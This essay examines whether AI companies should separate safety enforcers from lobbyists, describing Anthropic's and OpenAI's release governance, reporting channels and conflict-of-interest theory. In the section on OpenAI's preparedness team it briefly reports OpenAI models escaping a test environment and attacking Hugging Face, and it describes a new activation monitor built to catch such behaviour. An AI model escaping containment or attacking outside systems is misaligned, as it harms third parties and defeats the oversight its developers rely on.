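# Should an AI company's internal safety enforcers be separated from its policy lobbying?

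## What do an AI company's safety enforcers and its lobbyists do?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety enforcers test models against the company's own safety rules and stop or change whatever breaks them. Their lobbyists, who work on what is also called policy advocacy, try to influence laws, regulators and public opinion about regulation. Both jobs require an understanding of what the newest models can do and how they could cause harm. Few people have that understanding, so it can seem natural to give both jobs to the same staff or put them under the same executive. Whether a company should do so is a question about conflicts of interest, and banks and social media companies faced versions of it before AI companies did.

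Safety staff mostly enforce rules the company wrote itself. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which precautions, and who decides. A typical framework identifies a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree real help in making a biological weapon, and sets out tests for that ability and safeguards against its misuse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve promise some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Employees worried about a release at Cohere, Magic or NVIDIA therefore have no published condition to cite for stopping it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework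 and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

### One model, from testing to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested in early 2026, is a useful example because the company decided against a general release. This account comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a long public report on a model's tests and risks.

Staff began testing the model while it was still in training. They tested several snapshots saved at different points, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can seem less capable than it is. Early results suggested a large jump in ability, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. The model passed, and internal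 use began on February 24.

Anthropic's staff ran many of the tests, and outside groups, including government organizations, ran others on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That mix seems normal for the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, employees ran most of the evaluations, and outside testers' input contributed to the launch decision.

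Anthropic then assessed the new model against its safety framework. Subject-matter experts wrote up their findings, and colleagues commented on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the framework, then made the final decision on how the model changed the company's risk assessment. The conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic acknowledged that this took judgment, because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the objectively scored tests, which left noisier evidence such as performance trends and the impressions of internal users. If the evidence no longer settles the question, it matters much more who weighs it and whom that person answers to.

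The tests had also shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defensive security work. The company noted in a footnote that its framework did not require this restriction, so a description of the formal rules alone would omit the most consequential act of restraint in the process.

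Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

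An employee who thinks the company has broken its framework can report it, anonymously if they wish. Possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally about possible violations. These routes are for breaches of the rules, so a tester who merely believes the officer misjudged the evidence has less recourse. The officer and the chief executive must pass internal feedback on to the board and the trust, but only after making their decision.

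### Testers and enforcers

The phrase "safety team" covers people with very different powers. Testers produce findings, while enforcers decide how to act on them or can veto someone else's decision. A person may do both, but many testers have no power to stop anything.

The difference is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive, and the board can reverse a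 decision. OpenAI has explained that company leadership briefs that committee on the tests, so the directors hear about a model partly from the executives whose decision they may have to overturn.

Strictly speaking, OpenAI's enforcers are its chief executive and its board, and everyone below them tests or advises. Keeping lobbyists away from the testers would protect the findings, but it would not protect the decision if the executive who makes it also directs the lobbying.

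Staff sometimes bypass their managers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they chose these bodies because they are responsible for safety oversight. Their letter was about the treatment of people, not a particular release, but it indicates where safety staff think complaints should go.

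Safety enforcers also act against customers after a model is released. In a February paper on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how people use the models and take action against violations. Banning a large customer is different from holding back a model, but a lobbyist could have an interest in either decision.

### What the policy department does

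Policy staff work out what the company wants from a law and then try to get it. They draft position papers, meet legislators and their aides, propose amendments, and file comments when an agency is writing rules. They join trade groups and look for allies. Companies also pay for advertising and fund political committees that support or oppose candidates. Only some of this legally counts as lobbying. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act, for example, leaves out employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying, which is one reason to use the word more broadly here.

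OpenAI's global affairs team, under the company's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, encourages large states to adopt similar rules, which together become a de facto national standard while Congress fails to act. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the company influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York. California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so OpenAI's safety staff must now apply rules that its lobbyists helped shape.

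The two jobs also overlap in their paperwork. Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to policy advocacy and requires it to report what it did to encourage regulation whenever it relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI's framework mentions the company's support for state bills in Florida and California on labeling the origin of AI-made content. This overlap gives safety staff and policy staff ordinary reasons to talk to each other, though it doesn't prove that lobbyists influence test results. Any plan for separating the two groups has to deal with those reasons.

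OpenAI expanded both its policy staff and its safety testing in late 2026. In September it added three people to work on state policy, one each for the Northeast, the Southeast and cyber defense. Curi noted that the hires had ties to both parties. On November 16 the company announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes disclosure of conflicts of interest. It is less clear how much testing grew. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded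 its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Four terms

A person has a conflict of interest when one duty or reward could bias how they carry out another duty. If an executive has assured a state senator that a model is safe and must then judge a test suggesting otherwise, she has a conflict even if she judges the test fairly. Anthropic applies this idea to the outside experts who review its risk reports. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and the rule doesn't require proof that the interest changed their opinion.

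A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. If a tester's manager answers to the head of policy, the head of policy can affect the tester's career without speaking to her. Anthropic's rule for reviewers addresses this by also covering everyone above the reviewer in the reviewing organization.

An information barrier is a set of rules that limit or record what two departments of a firm tell each other. For instance, a company might let its lobbyists ask about an unreleased model only in writing, with a copy to the legal department.

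Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence leads regulation to serve private interests at the public's expense. For example, a legislature might adopt a weak safety test because the companies that must pass it persuaded lawmakers to choose it. Lobbying can also improve a law, so a company's success in changing a bill is not by itself evidence of capture.

### Degrees of separation

"Separate" can mean anything from a different job title to a different employer. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the options are:

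1. Different people do the two jobs. Nobody who judges test results also negotiates with legislators, but the two groups may share a boss and a lunch table.
2. The two groups have different managers. The head of policy can no longer assign a tester's work or write her performance review.
3. Neither group's pay depends on the other's success. A safety employee gets no bonus when a bill fails. Company shares weaken this measure, because a law that lowers the share price costs every employee who owns stock.
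4. The company records or restricts contact between the departments, which is the information barrier described above.
5. The head of safety has direct access to the board, and can bring a finding to the directors without the chief executive's permission.
6. The enforcers work for a separate legal entity with its own directors and budget. The AI company can't simply reassign or dismiss them, although it keeps some leverage if it pays the bills.

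The order is approximate, and a company could skip one step and still take a later one. US regulators combined several of these measures in the Global Settlement of 2003 and 2004, which made twelve investment banks separate stock research from investment banking. For AI companies, the biggest difference is probably between the fourth and fifth steps. Different managers, independent pay and contact rules all leave the chief executive in charge of both departments, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive also has a say in the final release decision.

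### A different question: safety and research

Much of the public argument about safety teams' independence is about how separate they are from the people who build and sell the models. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) says one executive would now be in charge of both. The worry is that someone responsible for making models more capable will be reluctant to let a colleague delay them.

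Lobbying puts a different pressure on safety enforcers than research or product development does. A research or product manager mostly wants the model finished and released. A policy executive wants the company's conduct to match what it has told lawmakers, which may favor a release or a delay, depending on the bill under discussion. A company can remove one of these pressures and still have the other. Testers who report to the head of research may never meet a lobbyist, while the head of a safety department that is fully independent of research could spend half the week lobbying in Sacramento.

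## How do the leading AI companies arrange the two jobs today?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies examined here, each put different people in charge of testing and lobbying. Sarah Heck heads Public Policy at Anthropic, and Chris Lehane runs global affairs at OpenAI. In March 2026, Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, which probes the limits of what new models can do, out of its Policy organization. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research.

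Both companies have published a good deal about who decides on a release, but much less about who supervises whom.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Subject-matter experts on staff, the Frontier Red Team, and outside groups | Safety staff, with separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement; outside groups |
| Who can block a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates; the board can reverse the decision |
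| Whom the testers report to | The red team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark; for other testers, not disclosed | The subject leads report to Saachi Jain, head of safety; the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| Whom those executives report to | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who runs lobbying | Sarah Heck, Head of Public Policy | Chris Lehane, head of global affairs |
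| Most junior executive over both jobs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

All reporting lines in a company eventually meet at the chief executive. The last row covers whether the lines for safety enforcement and lobbying meet lower down, where an executive with lobbying goals might also set a tester's pay.

### Anthropic's red team leaves Policy

Until March 2026, Anthropic's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, was part of the same organization as the staff who deal with lawmakers. The company then created the Anthropic Institute under Clark, one of its founders, who took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. In its announcement, Anthropic said the Institute would combine the red team with the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Public Policy stayed outside the Institute,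 and its new head was Heck, who had joined the company as Head of External Affairs.

Heck's department works on model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure and protections for electricity customers. The red team's findings bear most directly on model safety. A lobbyist arguing for or against mandatory safety tests would want to know those findings, and might prefer some to others. Since March, the lobbyists and the red team have worked in different parts of the company.

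Anthropic said it made the move because AI is improving quickly and the public should hear what the company learns while building it. It didn't present the move as a way to protect testers from lobbyists. The announcement sets no limits on what the two departments may tell each other. Such limits would be awkward for the Institute, whose purpose is to share information, including information that only the builders of frontier models have.

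The red team has left the lobbyists' department, but the Institute it moved to doesn't deal only with testing, and some of its agenda is close to policy. Anthropic wants the Institute to address questions such as who should be told if AI systems begin improving themselves and how such systems should be governed. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Some of this work could count as policy advocacy in the broad sense if it aims to change opinion about regulation.

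### Do the red team's tests affect releases?

Anthropic's red team probably influences release decisions, but the company hasn't published a rule that says how. When it announced the Institute, Anthropic mentioned no role for the red team in those decisions. It said only that the Institute's findings will inform how the company as a whole acts.

The company's scaling policy doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic must regularly publish a Risk Report that describes its models' dangers and explains why it went ahead with the models despite them. The July 2026 version of the policy assigns the drafting to "internal subject matter experts" without naming their teams. A Risk Report has to include tests of what each model can do, whether employees or outsiders ran them, so it would presumably include a red team finding about, say, a model's skill at breaking into computers. But the procedure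 doesn't require the decision-makers to ask for the red team's opinion.

The red team therefore seems to have influence through its evidence but no formal power to stop a release. Its move out of Policy is useful because it reduces the chance that a policy executive shapes the evidence, but the move doesn't affect the people who weigh that evidence.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final decision. Besides judging test results, the same officer proposes changes to the scaling policy, interprets unclear wording, makes sure the work gets enough resources, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports that the company has broken it. The main check on changes to the policy is the board, which must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

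Part of the scaling policy that the officer carries out is about lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0, a rewrite that turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which the company grades itself. Anthropic said the roadmap would cover security, alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Since the officer oversees how the whole scaling policy is implemented, the job seems to include some responsibility for the roadmap's policy goals.

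Biological weapons are a more concrete example. If a model could significantly help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, version 3.0 called for stronger protections on the model. It also called for Anthropic to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. So one test result would start both a safety process and a policy campaign. There are good reasons to tell governments about such a danger, but an officer judging whether a model has crossed the threshold would know that the answer affects the company's message in Washington.

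Anthropic hasn't disclosed whom the officer reports to. The scaling policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff", and its list of duties doesn't rule out a second job at the company. The reporting channel must include an executive who does not report to the officer, which suggests that some executives do or could. The published rules would allow the Head of Public Policy to report to the officer, although there is no evidence that she does.

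Between February and July Anthropic also loosened the internal checks on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The July version only commits the company to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Reviewers may still be separate from the authors in practice, but the text no longer requires it. In February every employee with regular clearance was to receive the full report, but under the July version at least 200 employees receive it and the others get a copy with minimal redactions. This matters because Anthropic expects employees who have read the full text to object if the public version is misleading.

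### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

When someone reports a possible breach of the scaling policy, Anthropic must investigate promptly and document what it finds. Every quarter, the board hears about these reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

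The quarterly updates are probably the most useful part of this for a tester under pressure, because the directors learn that somebody complained even if a manager decides the complaint has no merit.

Suppose a policy executive asked a tester to soften a finding before a hearing in Congress. The reporting channel would cover this only if it broke the scaling policy. In that policy, Anthropic says it intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", so a softened report might count as a breach. The request alone might not, because the scaling policy's governance measures include no rule about contact between testers and policy staff. If the tester refused and the finding went into the report unchanged, the tester might have no breach to report.

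About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained most of its power over outside reviews of Risk Reports in April 2026. Under version 3.0, Anthropic merely consulted the trust and the board when it selected reviewers. According to Anthropic's summary of version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, the trust can request an outside review, must approve the choice of reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings. Version 3.4, from July 8, keeps all three powers.

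The trust can request a review even when Anthropic isn't required to commission one. This power matters because the requirement applies only in rare cases, when two conditions both hold. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, calls this "a very high bar" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second is that the public version of the report omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with it.

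Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report and comment on its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on AI companies. However, a review that the trust requests may be private, so the public might never see any criticism in it.

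The bigger weakness is that outside reviewers get a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They receive it up to a week after the board and the trust do and have about 30 days to comment, so a harsh review could arrive a month after the decision it criticizes. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. Even then, the review would come after the chief executive and the officer had made their decision.

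The trust can block a decision only when the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in it. GovAI describes this rule as applying when a decision rests partly on that argument, which would cover more cases than Anthropic's wording. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they have some control over whether they need the trust's approval.

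None of these powers gives the trust a say in lobbying. The trust mainly helps by making it riskier to write a biased Risk Report, since the trustees can have an outsider check it.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does the comparable work and advises the company's leadership. Its recommendations depend on two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. If a model has "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. The group judges whether the safeguards are adequate in both cases, so it can advise on training as well as on releases.

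OpenAI's descriptions of the group make it hard to tell how separate it is from the lobbyists. The *Preparedness Framework* describes a cross-functional group of company leaders, which could include the head of global affairs. OpenAI's announcement of the current version describes a cross-functional team of "internal safety leaders", which probably has no lobbyists on it. Neither description names the members or their departments.

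Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI had its preparedness team gather proposed safeguards from several other teams, including one called Policy Research. Policy research is different from lobbying, and these researchers may have known things about misuse that the testers didn't. The framework doesn't mention them having a vote.

The group's work now also reaches regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company manages catastrophic risk and serves as its official framework under California's Senate Bill 53. It also summarizes the company's safety practices for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Because it overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, a change in how OpenAI judges its models could also require a change in what it tells the officials its global affairs team tries to influence.

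### Why OpenAI moved safety under research

Mia Glaese, a vice president, took over OpenAI's merged safety and research teams in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees about the change. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Heidecke, whose responsibilities had included the tests for dangerous capabilities.

The company's reason was that safety staff should have what Mark Chen called "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This could help, because a tester who first sees a model a week before launch can only approve it or cause a crisis, while one who works with the researchers might get a problem fixed months earlier. Critics say the change takes away some of the safety staff's independence.

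The reorganization didn't change who formally decides on a release, but it may have changed what evidence reaches those people, since an executive with research goals now supervises the staff who produce it. Its effect on lobbying is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't disclosed whom Glaese reports to, or whether she and Lehane share a superior below the chief executive. Mark Chen announced her promotion, but that doesn't prove she reports to him.

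OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff often. The Next Web counts this as the second time in less than two years that the company has put them under a research leader, and lists three teams that it closed:

- Superalignment, which OpenAI launched in 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power, ended in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
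- AGI Readiness ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
- Mission Alignment ended in February 2026 after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

These changes were mostly about research and products, and the article doesn't connect any of them to lobbying. But they show how easily management can change who reports to whom. If OpenAI separated its testers from its lobbyists only by giving them different managers, it could quickly reverse that.

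### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about what happened to the company's preparedness team. According to the newspaper, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers. The dispute is mainly about whether those people still make up a team, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

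Constantin argued in the original article, before OpenAI responded, that no single team now has a view of all the catastrophic risks. If the spokesperson is right, Jain still does, but then a great deal depends on her. The leader of a team that assesses every kind of catastrophic risk can notice when a policy executive asks for favors in two areas at once. Under the new arrangement, each subject lead might see only one request.

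It is also unclear what happened to the team's leader. OpenAI hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in 2026, and Engadget's Chen reported that this person was still there during the July reorganization. OpenAI's August statement mentions the subject leads and Jain, but not the Head of Preparedness.

### The Astra decisions

OpenAI was also changing its rules while it made some of its hardest decisions. On August 18 the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023. It had concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

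It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable models. The system checks the model's internal activity on every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. No such monitoring had been running on the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Keeping lobbyists away from testers wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

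The old framework stayed in use in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework to make such practices official.

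In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This is decent evidence that, two months after the safety teams moved under research, employees could still get a release delayed.

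The delay is weaker evidence about lobbying. The Associated Press described it as part of a wider effort by OpenAI to slow the technology's advance. A company that publicly asks for a slower pace gains some credibility by holding back a model, so the safety and policy staff may well have wanted the same thing. A better test would be a case where the researchers opposed a release that the lobbyists needed.

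### Conflict rules for outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both have conflict-of-interest rules for outsiders who examine their models. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest or who are relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. OpenAI has added cooling-off periods and a dispute-resolution procedure for its embedded assessors. Neither company appears to have published a similar rule for employees who move from lobbying to testing or do both.

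## How could combining the two jobs distort them?

People who both judge models and lobby about them have a reason to care what the tests show, apart from whether the model is safe. Even if no one lies, that could change how they word a finding, when they release it, which laws they ask for, and how much time they spend on testing.

Suppose an AI company has told a state senate committee that its models give no real help to someone making a nerve agent, and the committee will vote on a bill in three weeks. The company then tests a new model and finds that volunteers who use it plan the work somewhat better than volunteers who don't, but the study has only 30 participants. An enforcer with no stake in the bill might report that the model probably helps and ask for a larger study. An enforcer who also wrote the company's testimony could report, just as truthfully, that the study was too small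 to establish an effect. Or she could repeat the study before telling anyone, which is good scientific practice but would take a month, so she would report nothing until after the vote.

Softening and delay are hard to catch because careful testers do the same things for good reasons. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so the bias shows up only as a pattern across many decisions. If the company repeats every test that gives an alarming result but accepts every reassuring result after a single run, most of its mistakes will make its models look safer than they are.

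### The bias can point either way

A company benefits from reassuring findings when it opposes a bill and from alarming ones when it supports the bill. Suppose the company in the example wanted the senate to require such tests of every developer. Its lobbyists would want the 30-person study published before the vote, and an enforcer who also lobbied might mention the sample size only in an appendix.

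A company can also want to convince people that AI models are becoming dangerous, which helps pass a law, and that its own safeguards are excellent, which helps sell a product. An enforcer under that pressure might overstate both what a model can do and how well the safeguards contain it. So knowing that a company favors regulation isn't enough to predict how a particular test might be distorted.

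Exaggerating a model's dangers can do harm, even though it should make a company more careful. A company that believed its own exaggerations would hold back useful models for no reason, and the public might discount its next warning, even a correct one. The exaggeration also might not affect the release decision. A company can publicize a frightening result and release the model anyway, for instance by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

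### Rules that suit the company

Safety enforcers can be very useful to a lobbyist because they know what the company already does, what that costs, and which new requirements would hurt the company.

Suppose a company checks each model for biological dangers with a two-day test, and its enforcers know that a month-long test would catch more. If the enforcers also lobby, they may propose the two-day test as the legal standard. That rule would cost their company nothing, while some competitors would have to build the test from scratch. If the enforcers find a year later that the test misses something important, reporting it would mean admitting that the law they promoted is inadequate and that their company should pay for the longer test. Their lobbying would then have made enforcement worse by giving them a reason to keep quiet.

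A rule can be good even if the company proposing it already meets it. The company may have adopted the practice because it works, and lawmakers reasonably look for practices already shown to be feasible. It is worrying when the company knows of a better rule but doesn't propose it because the company would fail to meet it.

### Lobbying wins are easier to count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), studied employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If pay depends on the tasks that are easier to measure, a sensible employee shifts effort toward them. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure one of the tasks well.

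Lobbying is easier to measure in a performance review than safety enforcement. A company can count the bills that passed or failed and the amendments that were adopted, though its lobbyist may not deserve the credit. A safety enforcer's best work is preventing accidents, which might not have happened anyway, and colleagues mostly see the delay. An executive who does both jobs and gets a bonus for legislative results will probably spend the week before a vote calling senators' aides and only skim the test report.

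Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer can gain by sorting tasks into jobs according to how measurable they are. One person does the measurable work for pay that depends heavily on results, and another does the rest for steady pay. This is a reason to separate lobbying from enforcement even if there is no conflict of interest between them. The argument is weaker if the two jobs help each other, for example if an executive reads the test reports more closely because she has to testify about them. It has little force if nobody's pay or promotion depends on lobbying results.

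### Why an interested adviser conveys less

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a decision-maker who relies on an expert who wants something slightly different. The expert faces no penalty for lying, and the decision-maker can't check what the expert says. Because the decision-maker knows which way the expert leans, they discount the advice. As a result, the expert can credibly communicate only broad categories, even when they know something more precise.

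Their standard example can be applied to laws. Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and lawmakers want a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company knows the true number but wants the law to be 10 points stricter. If it claimed a precise 52, lawmakers would suspect that it had padded the number. In the most informative outcome possible, the company can only convey whether the danger is above or below 30. If it reports "low", lawmakers assume an average of 15 and set the law there. If it reports "high", they set the law at 65. When the true danger is exactly 30, the company would like a law of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie when the danger is above or below 30.

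If the company instead wants a law 10 points laxer than the danger warrants, the dividing line moves to 70. If the gap grows to 25 points in either direction, lawmakers learn nothing, although the company knows the exact number.

The company loses too, because it can't convince people of the truth even when it wants to. So its lobbyists could benefit from independent enforcers whose findings people believe. Olson (2026) made a similar point in September in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writing that most people agree the AI industry needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

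Outsiders can check some real safety findings, unlike the claims in the theory. A tester with access to the model can repeat an experiment, which makes a precise claim more credible. The problem is worse for overall judgments, such as a conclusion that catastrophic risk remains low, because nobody can check them just by repeating an experiment.

### The case for partisans

It doesn't follow that everyone involved should be neutral. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked when two partisan investigators are better than one impartial one. In their model, finding evidence takes effort, and the employer can reward investigators only based on the resulting decision. If an impartial investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the decision stays the same as if she had found nothing, so it is hard to reward her for being thorough. Two advocates who are each rewarded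 when their own side wins will both search for evidence.

For an AI company, this suggests letting enforcers try hard to prove that a model is dangerous while product managers argue for releasing it. If the enforcers also lobby for a company that wants to look safe, no one is left to argue that the model is dangerous. The decision-maker may not notice, because the enforcers' job title hasn't changed.

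Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their side, so the arrangement works best when each advocate can find what the other leaves out. It needs a fair judge. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the judges include the chief executive, who has a stake in both sales and lobbying.

### An example with numbers

How much harm could a biased enforcer do? Suppose that one model in five is dangerous. An independent enforcer flags, and so holds back, 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A conflicted enforcer, whose company is lobbying on the theme that its models are safe, flags only 50% and 5%. These figures are invented. For 1,000 models, the results are:

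| | Independent enforcer | Conflicted enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Safe models flagged, out of 800 | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models cleared | 720 | 760 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 2.7% | 11.6% |

A model that the conflicted enforcer clears is more than four times as likely to be dangerous as one that the independent enforcer clears. But their warnings are about equally reliable. Of the models that the independent enforcer flags, 69% are dangerous, compared with 71% for the conflicted enforcer. An auditor who checked only the flagged models would conclude that the conflicted enforcer was slightly better. To find the problem, the auditor would have to test models that the company had already cleared.

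A separate enforcer may lose useful information, such as what government officials know about new threats. Suppose this makes her worse at spotting dangerous models but doesn't change how often she flags safe ones. She still does better than the conflicted enforcer until her detection rate falls from 90% to about 53%. At that point she clears roughly 95 dangerous models along with the 720 safe ones, so 11.6% of the models she clears are dangerous, the same share as for the conflicted enforcer.

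That comparison leaves out the harm done by holding back safe models, and the independent enforcer holds them back twice as often. If holding back a safe model does half as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, the break-even point rises to 60%.

The size of the bias matters more. If the conflicted enforcer still caught 80% of dangerous models, only 5% of the models she cleared would be dangerous. Separation would then stop being worthwhile once the independent enforcer's detection rate fell to about 81%, not far below its starting level. So the case for separation is stronger when the bias is larger and less information is lost. Nobody seems to have measured either the bias or the information loss at an AI company.

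An enforcer biased toward alarm might flag 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. Fewer than 1% of the models she cleared would be dangerous, but she would hold back 320 safe models, and 62% of her warnings would be wrong. A legislature that relied on those warnings would be worse informed than one that relied on either of the other enforcers.

### What experts feared in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence US regulation. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

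Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of those thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. So in early 2024, the experts mostly expected companies to use lobbying to reassure policymakers. They might answer differently now that the heads of several AI companies are asking for limits.

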